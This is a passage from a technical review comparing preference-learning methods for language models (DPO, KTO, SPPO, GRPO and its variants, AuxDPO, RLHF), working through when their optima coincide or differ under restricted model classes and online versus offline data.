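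*S-SPPO* (2026) draws the same contrast between DPO, which maximizes a Bradley-Terry likelihood, and SPPO, which fits each response's log-ratio to its win rate. Suppose one response always wins, another always loses, and η = 2, so the target log-ratios are 1 and −1. If training lowers both log-ratios from these targets by 5, to −4 and −6, SPPO's loss on each response rises from 0 to 25. DPO's loss on the pair doesn't change, because the difference between the two log-ratios is still 2.

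SPPO is more closely related to IPO. One exact round of SPPO, starting from the reference policy, gives the optimal policy for IPO with τ = 1/η and the reference policy as the opponent. Wu, Sun and colleagues also cite a proof that repeating IPO on a model's own responses leads to the equilibrium of the game. Opal's game-theoretic match for DNO is better founded. Wu, Sun and colleagues point out that DNO uses DPO's loss in practice, although it was derived from a different one.

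SPPO, Nash-MD and cDPO therefore do not belong in DPO's class, so at most seven of the ten methods share DPO's form.

### Does KTO share the RLHF optimum?

KTO trains on responses labelled good or bad. It compares each response's log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), with a reference point z₀, which estimates the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. If u = β · (log-ratio − z₀), a good response has value σ(u) and a bad one has value σ(−u), and training maximizes the average value.

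Opal classes KTO as irreducible, but *Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) claims that KTO has the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO when good and bad labels carry equal weight and are equally common.

A case with two responses shows that this claim is wrong. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and β = 1. The optimal policy of RLHF and DPO produces A 80% of the time. To get data for KTO, label the winner of each comparison good and the loser bad, which makes the two labels equally common. A is then good in 80% of its labels and B in 20%, and the average value is

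0.5 + 0.3 · (σ(u_A) − σ(u_B))

This value keeps rising until A has all the probability if z₀ is held fixed, and peaks when A has about 99.5% if z₀ changes with the policy. The size of the majority affects only the factor 0.3, so if 51% of people prefer A, KTO still gives A at least 99%, while the RLHF optimum gives it 51%.

The error comes from replacing the average value with the average of its log-odds. The log-odds function is increasing, but the policy that maximizes the average of a quantity need not maximize the average of an increasing function of it. The substitution doesn't lead to the RLHF optimum either. In the example, the new objective, 0.3 · (u_A − u_B), has no maximum. When every label favours A, DPO also drives B's probability to zero, so KTO and DPO agree in that limit.

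Opal is therefore right to separate KTO from DPO, but its reason, that KTO weights some pairs more than others, is not quite right, since KTO has no pairs. KTO's total value for a good and a bad response depends on more than the margin between them. The total is 1.46 when u = 1 for the good response and −1 for the bad one, but 1.22 when u = 3 and 1, although the margin is 2 in both cases.

### GRPO as a comparison of right and wrong answers

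GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Developers often use it with a checker that marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0). In a group of two with one right answer, the mean and the standard deviation are both 1/2, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A training step raises the log-probability of the right answer and lowers that of the wrong one, much as DPO does with a preference pair.

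*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma et al., 2025) argues that this contrast explains GRPO's success at every group size, and that larger groups only estimate it more precisely. In its experiments, groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16 with an eighth as many responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a group of two often contains two failures when the model rarely succeeds. At a success rate of 5%, a group of two contains both right and wrong answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 56% for a group of 16. But if 16 responses are split into eight groups of two, at least one group contains both 55% of the time.

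The contrast is exact for any group size. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if k of the G answers are right, the update is

s · (average gradient of right answers − average gradient of wrong answers), where s = √(k(G − k))/G

The gradients are of the log-probabilities, and s is the standard deviation of the marks. In a group of eight answers, two of them right, s = 0.43, and the advantages are 1.73 for right answers and −0.58 for wrong ones. The two right answers contribute 2 × 1.73/8 = 0.43, and the six wrong ones contribute 6 × 0.58/8 = 0.43 in the opposite direction. Dividing by s to compute the advantages therefore makes the coefficient of the whole update equal to s. If the answers are all right or all wrong, there is no update.

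Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, prove the same identity and compare it with DPO's gradient. GRPO and DPO updates are both averages, with positive weights, of the gradient for a better response minus the gradient for a worse one. GRPO weights every right–wrong pair in a group equally and multiplies their average by s, while DPO gives each pair the weight β · σ(−m), where m is the margin. The proof assumes right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, which GRPO takes from PPO to limit each update. Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, keep clipping and still obtain a sum over all right–wrong pairs, in which an answer stops contributing once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction.

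Truong and colleagues conclude that DPO preserves GRPO's direction of optimization. The theorem supports a weaker claim, because changing the weights of several vectors generally changes the direction of their sum. Losses that share the same pairwise differences can also have different optima. The exponential loss, for example, gives every pair a positive weight, as DPO does, but at the same β its best margin is half of DPO's. In Truong and colleagues' experiments, DPO on whole trajectories solved 30% of the problems from a mathematics competition, compared with 40% for a version of GRPO. The two methods also usually compare different responses, because DPO typically uses a fixed dataset, while GRPO contrasts answers from a recent version of the policy, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) emphasizes.

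Measurements on a language model fit the contrastive account. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) examined the gradients of a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. With groups of two, four and eight answers, the gradients varied along only about two effective directions. The model still learned faster with larger groups, because they gave a more accurate estimate of the difference between right and wrong answers.

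According to *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), when answers in a group begin the same way, GRPO can act like training with a process reward model, which scores the steps of an answer as well as its outcome. The analysis assumes that every token in the group has equal weight and that the policy has not changed since it generated the answers. Under these assumptions, if a group has two answers and only one is right, the contributions from their shared opening cancel, and only the tokens after the answers diverge affect the update. The shared opening also cancels in DPO's margin, because it adds the same log-ratio to both responses.

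### Does dependence on the batch make GRPO different?

Opal argues against equating GRPO and DPO by using an example with four responses, a, b, c and d, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. In a group containing only a and b, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.2, so the advantages of a and b differ by 0.4/0.2 = 2. In a group of all four, the standard deviation is 0.438, so the advantages of a and b differ by only 0.91. (Gaikwad gives 0.89, having rounded the standard deviation to 0.45.) In DPO, the margin between a and b doesn't depend on other responses.

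The two groups in this witness differ in both size and content, but GRPO still depends on the group when the size is fixed. GRPO's difference between a and b is 1.40 in a group with c and 0.80 in a group with d, while RLOO's is 0.6 in both. RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, and a proposition by Bay and Yearick implies that its difference is always the reward gap times G/(G − 1), where G is the group size. If G is fixed, this factor is a constant that the learning rate can absorb. Opal's "group-dependent" label is therefore misleading for RLOO.

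The witness for GRPO applies to single updates, but training averages over many groups. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping or KL penalty, the average update follows the gradient of a fixed function h(p), where p is the probability of a right answer. This function is p for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, and close to log p for a common form of rejection sampling. For GRPO, it approaches 2 · arcsin √p as the groups get larger. Bay and Yearick credit the GRPO result to *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2026).

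For groups of two, the formula that Davis and Recht derive reduces to h(p) = p, the same as for REINFORCE. Group size therefore affects both the precision of the estimate and the slope of h, which is the weight that training gives to problems of different difficulty. This contradicts the claim by Wu, Ma and colleagues that group size affects only precision.

| Group size | Weight at 5% success | Weight at 50% success | Ratio |
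|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 2.47 | 1.86 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 3.27 | 1.93 | 1.7 |
| Very large | 4.59 | 2.00 | 2.3 |

Davis and Recht point out that every increasing h has the same ideal optimum, a policy that always answers correctly. They compare the choice of h to the choice between logistic and hinge loss in classification. The choice matters when a model with limited capacity must trade off one problem against another. They see no general reason to prefer any h to plain accuracy.

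With a KL penalty, however, GRPO's ideal policy depends on the group size. Suppose the reference policy is right half the time and the objective is h(p) minus an exact reverse-KL penalty with β = 2. For groups of two, this is the usual KL-regularized objective with a reward of 1 for a right answer, and the ideal policy is right 62% of the time. For very large groups, it is right 76% of the time. If DPO is trained on pairs labelled by the same checker, its ideal policy is right every time at any β, because the labels are unanimous. GRPO's ideal policy is also right every time without a KL penalty, so the two methods agree on that goal only when GRPO has no penalty.

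Averaging doesn't always produce a fixed objective when rewards can take more than two values. In groups of two, GRPO gives the better response an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap in reward. If three responses have rewards of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3, the difference in advantage is therefore 2 for every pair. These differences fail Opal's first condition because the two between adjacent responses add up to 4, while the difference between the best and worst is only 2. For the same reason, the average update is not the gradient of any function of the policy. This is a stronger reason to treat GRPO as different from DPO than the variation in a single pair's weight between batches.

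### GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO

Bay and Yearick use the standard deviation s to compare GRPO with two modifications. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by s when computing advantages. DAPO keeps the division but discards groups in which s = 0. The table gives the coefficient of the right-minus-wrong difference for a group of eight.

| Method | 1 right | 4 right | 0 or 8 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (s) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
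| Dr. GRPO (s²) | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0 |
| DAPO (s) | 0.33 | 0.50 | discarded |

For a single group, all three updates point in the same direction. Across many problems, GRPO and Dr. GRPO generally optimize different objectives, because GRPO gives relatively more weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that dividing by s raises these problems' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%. At every group size, the average updates of Dr. GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE follow the gradient of plain accuracy.

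When each group has two responses, every mixed group has a reward standard deviation of s = 1/2, so GRPO's update is exactly twice Dr. GRPO's and identical to RLOO's. The equivalence between GRPO and Dr. GRPO is much stronger than the one between GRPO and DPO, because it covers every update and requires only right-or-wrong rewards and a rescaled learning rate.

DAPO's filter has a different effect. It discards groups with s = 0, where the answers are all right or all wrong, and replaces them with mixed groups from newly drawn problems. The discarded groups contribute nothing to the update, so the benefit comes from the replacements. On Big-Math, 44% of groups of eight would be discarded. Replacing them makes the average update larger without changing its direction, much like a higher learning rate.

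The title of Bay and Yearick's paper overstates this result, since Dr. GRPO also changes how the loss accounts for answer length, and DAPO changes the clipping. The analysis leaves out those changes and the KL penalty, so it compares only one component of the three methods.

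## Equivalence when the model cannot represent every policy

The proof that RLHF and DPO share an optimum assumes the policy can be any distribution over responses. Theorists call such a policy class tabular, because it works like a table with an independently adjustable entry for every response to every prompt. A language model computes all its probabilities from one set of parameters, so a training step that raises the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. There are so many possible responses that even a model with a trillion parameters can represent only a tiny part of the distributions over them.

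RLHF and DPO still share an optimum when the network cannot represent every policy, as long as the reward model can represent the true reward and the network can represent the one policy that is optimal for it. If the network cannot represent that policy, the best policy it can represent may differ between RLHF and DPO, just as forward and reverse KL selected different policies in the introduction when only two were available.

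### DPO as a projection

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out which policy DPO selects in this situation. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. Suppose that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with a true reward r*, and that the data contain n(y, y′) comparisons of each pair of responses. For each pair, let p* be the true probability that y wins and p_π the probability that the policy's implicit rewards predict. DPO's average loss on the pair is the entropy of p*, which training cannot change, plus KL(p*‖p_π). Minimizing the DPO loss therefore means minimizing

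Σ n(y, y′) · KL(p*(y beats y′) ‖ p_π(y beats y′))

over the policies in the class. Gopalan and colleagues describe this as a projection. If each response has its own axis, the true reward is a point in a very large space, and the implicit rewards that the network can express form a surface with far fewer dimensions. DPO finds the point on the surface closest to r*, using a distance that weights each pair by how often people compared it. If r* lies on the surface, every term of the sum is zero there and the weights make no difference. If it doesn't, DPO trades errors on some pairs against errors on others, and the weights determine the trade.

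In RLHF, the restriction on the policy affects only the second stage. An unrestricted reward model recovers r* from the same comparisons, whatever their frequencies, as long as they link all the responses. Reinforcement learning then searches the restricted class for the policy with the highest J.

### How clean data can make the policy worse

Gopalan and colleagues give a counterexample with three responses, A, B and C, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy is uniform, and the network has a single parameter θ:

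π_θ = (e^θ, e^−θ, 1) / (e^θ + e^−θ + 1)

A positive θ makes A more likely and B less likely, and a negative θ does the opposite. The log-probability of C is always halfway between those of A and B, so no policy in this class can correctly rank C last.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer B to A 73% of the time, A to C 73%, and B to C 88%. Suppose most of the data compares A with C. Matching those comparisons requires a positive θ, which also pushes B, the best response, below C. The table shows the policies that Gopalan and colleagues obtained with two sets of counts. The last row adds the exact maximum of J within the class at β = 1, the value that reproduces their DPO figures.

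| Comparisons (A–B, B–C, A–C) | Method | θ | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reference policy | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| 5, 5, 50 | IPO | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1.97 |
| 5, 5, 50 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 2.20 |
| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| 10, 10, 10 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 2.20 |
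| Any | RLHF, true reward | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

With the uneven counts, DPO favours the second-best response and lowers the expected reward. Neither more labels in the same proportions nor a better optimizer would help, because θ = 0.40 is the exact minimum of the loss. RLHF with an accurate reward cannot lower the expected reward in any policy class that contains the reference policy. The reference policy has no KL penalty, so its expected reward equals its J. The optimal policy has at least as high a J, and its expected reward is that J plus its KL penalty.

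The published proof covers only large values of β, where a linear approximation to the surface is accurate. In this example the margins are exactly proportional to θ, so DPO's minimum is at θ = 0.40/β and the reversal occurs at every β. The reversal does require lopsided data. If the other two comparisons are equally common, DPO prefers A to B only when more than about 65% of the comparisons are between A and C.

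RLHF and DPO still share an optimum when the model can represent every policy, but this result shows that they do not share one in every model class. They can also rank responses differently. In this example, RLHF ranks them B, C, A and DPO ranks them A, C, B. Because the optima differ, the two losses cannot be the same. The theorem that pairs each GPO loss with a two-stage method uses the same change of variables as DPO, so it needs the same condition.

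### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction, AuxDPO, based on how RLHF behaves when β is large and the optimum stays near the reference policy. There, RLHF's optimum is roughly one gradient step from the reference. Two rewards lead to the same step if the difference between them, δ, satisfies

Σ_y π_ref(y) · δ(y) · ∇ log π_ref(y) = 0

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. Adding such a δ to the reward gives the network no first-order reason to change in any direction. In the example, the equation holds whenever δ is the same for A and B. The true rewards therefore split into −½, ½ and 0, which the policy can express, and 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which have no effect on the step.

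AuxDPO adds a trainable δ for each response in the dataset to DPO's margin and penalizes violations of the equation. The δ values absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, so that part no longer distorts θ. AuxDPO reaches θ = −0.50 with both sets of counts, only halfway to the exact RLHF optimum of −1.00. The approximation improves as β grows, and at β = 10 AuxDPO reaches −0.050 while the optimum is −0.053. Experiments with language models often use a β near 0.1, where the theoretical guarantee may not apply.

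Gopalan and colleagues tested the method on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the accuracy of the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten possible answers. The model scored 25.4% before preference training. In one setting they trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and in the other on pairs made from MMLU-Pro's own questions, keeping a fifth of them for testing. DPOP is a version of DPO that penalizes lowering the probability of preferred responses.

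| Training data | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO also improved the ranking of response pairs more than DPO did in all 12 combinations of model, test and training data. These gains show that AuxDPO is useful, but they are weak evidence that misspecification caused DPO's weaker results. The experiments included no policy trained by RLHF, and the version of AuxDPO for large models has an extra term, not required by the theory, that stops δ from shrinking to zero. AuxDPO reserved about 81 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

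### When RLHF wins and when DPO wins

RLHF does better in the counterexample because its reward model is unrestricted. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) considers restrictions on either the reward model or the policy. It assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn from the reference policy, and exact optimization. It compares the final policies by their J under the true reward.

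Their examples use the same one-parameter family of policies, but now A and B are equally good. The table gives J when A and B have reward 1, C has reward 0, the reference policy is uniform and β = 0.1. A restricted reward model must give C the average of A's and B's rewards, and a restricted policy has the form π_θ.

| Reward model | Policy | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 0.96 | 0.96 |
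| Unrestricted | Restricted | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Restricted | Unrestricted | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Restricted | Restricted | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When only the policy is restricted, DPO stays at the reference policy. Comparisons of A with C push θ above zero, comparisons of B with C push it below zero just as strongly, and comparisons of A with B favour zero. But A and B are both good, so the policy could avoid C by producing only one of them. RLHF finds this solution because J rewards the policy for what it produces, while DPO's loss penalises it for making the other good response unlikely. The two methods differ only when the reward is large enough to outweigh the KL penalty, which in this example means more than three times β. DPO fails here even though the pairs are sampled evenly, so balancing the dataset does not remove the problem in general.

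When only the reward model is restricted, the same conflict arises in the first stage of RLHF. The best-fitting reward is the same for all three responses, so reinforcement learning cannot improve the policy. DPO still finds the optimal policy because it has no separate reward model. In general, RLHF does at least as well as DPO when the reward model can represent the true reward, and DPO does at least as well as RLHF when the policy model can represent the optimal policy.

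If neither is realizable but the reward model can express exactly the policy's implicit rewards, RLHF and DPO again have the same optimum, a result that Shi and colleagues credit to earlier work by Gokul Swamy and colleagues. Both methods fit the same comparisons using the same set of possible rewards, so they learn the same reward. Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so RLHF's second stage would also select DPO's policy. Matching the classes therefore restores the shared optimum and ranking, but does not necessarily produce a good policy. In the counterexample of Gopalan and colleagues, an RLHF reward model with the same restriction as the policy would also lead to θ = 0.40.

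If neither the true reward nor the optimal policy is realizable and the reward and policy classes don't match, either RLHF or DPO can do better, sometimes by luck. In one proof, the reward model can express only a single, wrong reward, which favours A over B. RLHF still beats DPO, with a J of 0.73 against 0.67, because favouring A happens to make C less likely. In another, DPO beats RLHF even though the reward model is more flexible than the policy model, but J differs by only about five millionths. These results show that the optima can differ, but not how often or by how much.

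Shi and colleagues also consider online DPO, which compares new responses from the current policy during training. With matching classes, it can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO. For rewards of 24, 12 and 0, β = 1 and θ limited to between −2 and 2, online DPO reaches a J of 20.3, while the other two reach 15.6. But with an unrestricted reward model and rewards of 12, 12 and 0, online DPO stays at the reference policy, where J is 8.0, while RLHF reaches 9.9. This happens even with a pair-selection method designed to make online DPO follow the gradient of J.

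### Why the policy has more to learn

Because the reward model is usually adapted from a language model, the two classes might seem to match. Equal size does not make them equal, though. A reward model reads a finished response and outputs one number, whereas a policy must choose each token before it has written the rest. Shi and colleagues show that the optimal probability of a token depends on

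q = β · log E[exp(r/β)]

where the expectation runs over the ways in which the reference policy might finish the response after that token.

Suppose that a response begins with "Yes" or "No", each with probability 0.5 under the reference policy, and continues with an explanation. The reward is 1 for a clear explanation and 0 for an unclear one. The reference policy explains clearly 10% of the time after "Yes" and 90% of the time after "No". A reward model can ignore the first word. But at β = 1, the optimal policy begins with "No" 68% of the time, so the policy network has to learn how often the reference policy explains clearly after each first word.

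This difference can also affect how much data each method needs, even if both networks can represent their targets exactly. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses. Each token has d numerical features, and the reward for the first token depends on only k of them, where k is much smaller than d. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, but the policy's target also contains the expected value of the second token, which can depend on all d features. With n comparisons, the average squared error in reward differences is of order (k log d)/n for reward learning and d/n for DPO. No other estimator of the policy's parameters can do better than order d/n in general.

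The size of this advantage depends on how the reward model is trained. The (k log d)/n rate requires an estimator with a hard limit on the number of features, which generally means searching through combinations of features. For an efficient alternative that penalizes large coefficients, Shi and colleagues prove only a rate of √((k log d)/n). With d = 1,000, k = 10 and n = 10 million, and ignoring constants, the rates are 0.0001 for DPO, 0.000007 for the search and 0.0026 for the efficient estimator. DPO's lower bound applies only when n is at least about d², and in that range the efficient estimator's guarantee is always weaker than DPO's. The theorem therefore proves that reward learning has an advantage in principle, but not that a practical algorithm can achieve it.

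Real rewards may also be less sparse than the example. Shi and colleagues cite a reward model that worked well with 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With those percentages and d = 4,096, a common width for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, d would be only 1.6 to 2.9 times k log d.

The result about sample size does not change the ideal optimum or the optimum within the class, since the networks in this task can represent both targets. It means only that we can no longer expect two real training runs on the same finite dataset to produce the same model.

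### Tests on small models

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions with GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, on a dataset of safety preferences. They used an existing model trained to score harmlessness as the true reward. They trained on 10,000 prompts, evaluated on 2,000, and repeated every run with three random seeds. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer.

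The results went in the predicted directions. RLHF did better when it had the true reward and a restricted policy, and DPO did better when only the reward model was restricted. With both restricted, RLHF did worse, which Shi and colleagues attribute to an especially weak reward model. With neither restricted, raising the reward scale from 0.4 to 4 gave RLHF a clear advantage over online DPO, although the two have the same optimum.

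The comparison with a restricted reward model was slightly uneven because DPO had better information as well as fewer restrictions. Online DPO got its labels from the true reward on newly sampled responses, while RLHF relied on a reward model trained on a fixed dataset. The team also replaced PPO with a more stable regression loss and did not tune the settings extensively.

A separate test compared ordinary reward models with DPO's implicit rewards, using between 1,000 and 9,000 training pairs. The reward models held up better as the number of pairs fell, both at judging which response was safer and at judging which was better overall. This agrees with the theory about sample size, although these reward models did not use the theory's special estimators.

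Shi and colleagues also attribute DPO's advantage over PPO in an experiment from the original DPO paper to a weak reward model. That cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO stayed ahead in the movie-review experiment even when PPO used the true reward.

The capacity of the reward model also mattered in simulations in Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), where preferences deviated from the Bradley-Terry model. With 500 items and deviations of up to 10 percentage points, RLHF's expected reward was 0.831 with a narrow reward model and 0.886 with one 16 times as wide. The corresponding figures for DPO were 0.817 and 0.824. Guo attributes the gap to a large reward model absorbing the error caused by the deviation. But unrestricted RLHF and DPO agree even without Bradley-Terry preferences, so the gap must come from limits on the networks or from how they were trained.

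### Are large networks nearly unrestricted?

Defenders of the equivalence can reply that modern networks are large enough that these restrictions hardly matter. In the equivalence theorem for their own method, Yang and colleagues assume that the best available policy comes within a small error of the target margin on every pair in the data. They write that a small error "is expected" for overparameterized networks, which have far more parameters than they need to fit their data. This is reasonable for the training pairs, since a model with 8 billion parameters can probably fit almost any set of margins for a hundred thousand pairs.

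The policy's implicit reward differences don't have to match the true ones exactly. A bound from Shi and colleagues implies that if every difference is within ε of its true value, the policy's J is at most ε below the maximum. The equivalence therefore weakens gradually as the network becomes more restricted.

However, that bound requires accuracy for every pair of possible responses. A network can fit all of its training pairs and still be wrong elsewhere, because the same parameters also determine the probabilities of responses that nobody compared. A policy can also nearly maximize J without being close to the optimal policy π*. The shortfall in J equals β · KL(π‖π*), so with ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1 the divergence can be as large as 1. The divergence is that large when π always gives one response that π* gives 37% of the time.

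Even a large network may also be unable to compute the optimal policy. If a prompt asks for the prime factors of a very large number, a reward model can check an answer by multiplication, but with a small β the optimal policy has to produce the factors almost every time. Extra parameters could store the answers for the training prompts, but they would not make new numbers easy to factor.

Developers also restrict networks deliberately to save memory, often with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Gopalan and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose with the share of parameters they trained, but gained little once that share passed 75%. AuxDPO significantly outperformed DPO when they trained only the last layer or used a very small LoRA. That fits their theory, but AuxDPO's 12-percentage-point lead after training on UltraFeedback came from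 an 8-billion-parameter model with every weight trainable. Either such a model is still substantially restricted, or AuxDPO helps for reasons other than misspecification.

None of these studies measures how closely a large network can approximate the optimal policy, so the reply remains plausible but unproven. For fully trainable large models, gaps in the data and incomplete training probably explain more of the difference between RLHF and DPO than the network's limits do. For example, the Pythia run that Chen and colleagues describe began to overfit before it had corrected most of its wrongly ranked pairs, and a larger policy class alone would not have changed that.

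## Why online and offline training can end in different places

Gaps in the data and incomplete training affect online and offline methods differently. Offline DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, often written by other models, while RLHF learns from responses the policy produces during training. In theory, this difference sometimes shouldn't matter.

### Theorems that make the two agree

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove three equivalences. The simplest drops the reference policy, sets β = 1 and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, H(π). It assumes that the reward model can express exactly the functions log π(y|x), one for each policy in the policy class. Let π̂ be the policy in that class that makes the observed preferences most likely. The best-fitting reward is then log π̂, and the reinforcement learning stage maximizes

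E[log π̂(y|x)] + H(π) = −KL(π‖π̂)

The maximum is at π = π̂, so the second stage only recovers the policy that the first stage found. This holds for any dataset, however small or patchy, as long as both stages reach their exact optimum.

A second theorem adds back the reference policy and shows that RLHF and DPO agree, provided that the policy class also contains the best of all possible policies, both with and without the reference. This extra condition is needed because the reward model still expresses log π, while DPO's implicit reward is log(π/π_ref). If the reward model could express exactly DPO's implicit rewards, the first theorem's argument would apply unchanged.

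The third theorem concerns SPIN, a method that treats a human-written answer as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the dispreferred one. With a linear loss, SPIN's expected gradient is the same as that of supervised fine-tuning on the human answers. The extra term pushes down the log-probability of the model's own responses, but its average over those responses is zero:

Σ_y π(y|x) · ∇ log π(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = ∇ 1 = 0

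This result holds for any model class, but only on average and only with fresh samples from the current policy. A logistic loss would give each pair its own weight, so the terms would not generally cancel.

The proofs that RLHF and DPO are equivalent assume that each method has a unique optimum. Without uniqueness, they show only that the two methods have the same set of optima, and two training runs may reach different optima in that set.

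### Online training still wins at summarization

Online training had an advantage in experiments by Swamy and colleagues, even though their argument from information theory implies that it shouldn't. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to train it, and sampling from the policy adds none.

One experiment compared offline and online DPO on summarizing forum posts, using Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Offline DPO started from a fine-tuned network and used about 93,000 human comparisons. For the online version, a reward model was first fitted to the same comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned network with one added linear layer. The reward model then ranked 25 sampled summaries per post, and DPO was run on the best and worst. Both versions used the same optimizer, settings and number of gradient steps,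 so only the training pairs differed. The second version was online only in a limited sense, since all its summaries were sampled before DPO training began.

GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts, with three training runs per method. Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline DPO's, and the gap stayed about the same when both methods had less data. After offline DPO, an online round improved the policy more than a second pass over the offline data. The team tested several explanations.

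| Possible advantage of online training | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| New samples carry extra information | A reward model trained on the old comparisons supplies their labels |
| It stays closer to the reference policy | The gap appeared even though both versions had the same regularizer |
| It poses an easier optimization problem | Nearly tripling the online training set barely helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | An online round after offline DPO still helped when one model had written all the responses |
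| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar responses | They also predicted preferences better on familiar ones |

The last row raises a further question, because the reward model and the policy started from the same network and trained on the same data. Ordinary reward models predicted held-out human preferences best. Models that had to express the reward as a sum of token log-probabilities did worse, and DPO's implicit rewards did worst. They ranked in the same order when used to pick the best of many summaries.

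The explanation that has not been ruled out is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If simpler functions take less data to learn, a reward model can learn the simple judge, and reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are optimal for simple judges, whereas offline DPO searches the whole policy class. Shi and colleagues' analysis of why a policy has more to learn than a reward model supports this explanation.

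Three results fit this account. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as reward models of the same size as the policy. When the task was to write two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. Online training also gave no improvement when the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. A model has to know the human summary to judge by ROUGE-L, and if it knows that summary, it could copy it.

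### Does a simple judge explain the gap?

Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found the least evidence against this explanation, and their tests don't rule out others. A dataset of two-word summaries covers far more of the plausible responses than a dataset of full ones, so an explanation based on poor data coverage would also predict a smaller difference between online and offline training. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has no direct access to the human summary, so its scores may have been poor. The steady difference across dataset sizes is also weak support, because the theory predicts that the difference disappears with enough data, and the team can always reply that the dataset was too small.

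One of their results suggests that the source of the responses matters more than they acknowledge. When the fine-tuned model wrote all the responses and GPT-4o labelled them, an online round starting from that model only matched offline DPO. They find this unsurprising, because the online round just relabels the same model's summaries. But summaries were still easier to judge than to write, so the simple-judge explanation would predict that online training would have an advantage here too.

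In the NVIDIA experiments by Sun and colleagues, the offline pairs also came from the starting model, and offline DPO did much better than online training against a learned reward model. The extra stage of learning a reward model can therefore hurt when the policy learns to exploit that model's errors.

The summarization experiments also didn't fully meet the theorems' conditions. As explained earlier, a reward model and a policy of equal size don't express the same set of rewards. Optimization was probably also incomplete. An online round after offline DPO improved a combined measure of data likelihood and closeness to the reference policy. If both methods optimize that measure, as the team argues, offline DPO had stopped short of the optimum.

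### The optimum can depend on which pairs people compare

The equivalence theorems compare two methods on the same dataset, but online training changes the dataset. If preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, changing the dataset doesn't move DPO's ideal optimum. Otherwise, the change can reverse the ranking of the responses.

Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60%, and B to C 95%. A is the Condorcet winner because it beats both B and C, but no Bradley-Terry reward fits all three numbers. The table shows DPO's exact optimum for a uniform reference policy, β = 0.1 and unlimited data, when each pair consists of two independent draws.

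| How often each response is drawn (A, B, C) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 91% | 9% | 0% |

DPO ranks responses by their average win rate against the responses in the data. B nearly always beats C, so comparisons with C raise B's average. A therefore ranks first only if C makes up less than 22% of the responses in the data.

An offline run on evenly drawn pairs ends at the policy in the first row. If an online run then draws new pairs from that policy, C almost never appears in them, and the new optimum (with the same reference policy) gives A a probability of 98%. The two runs use the same loss and preferences from the same people, but favour different responses.

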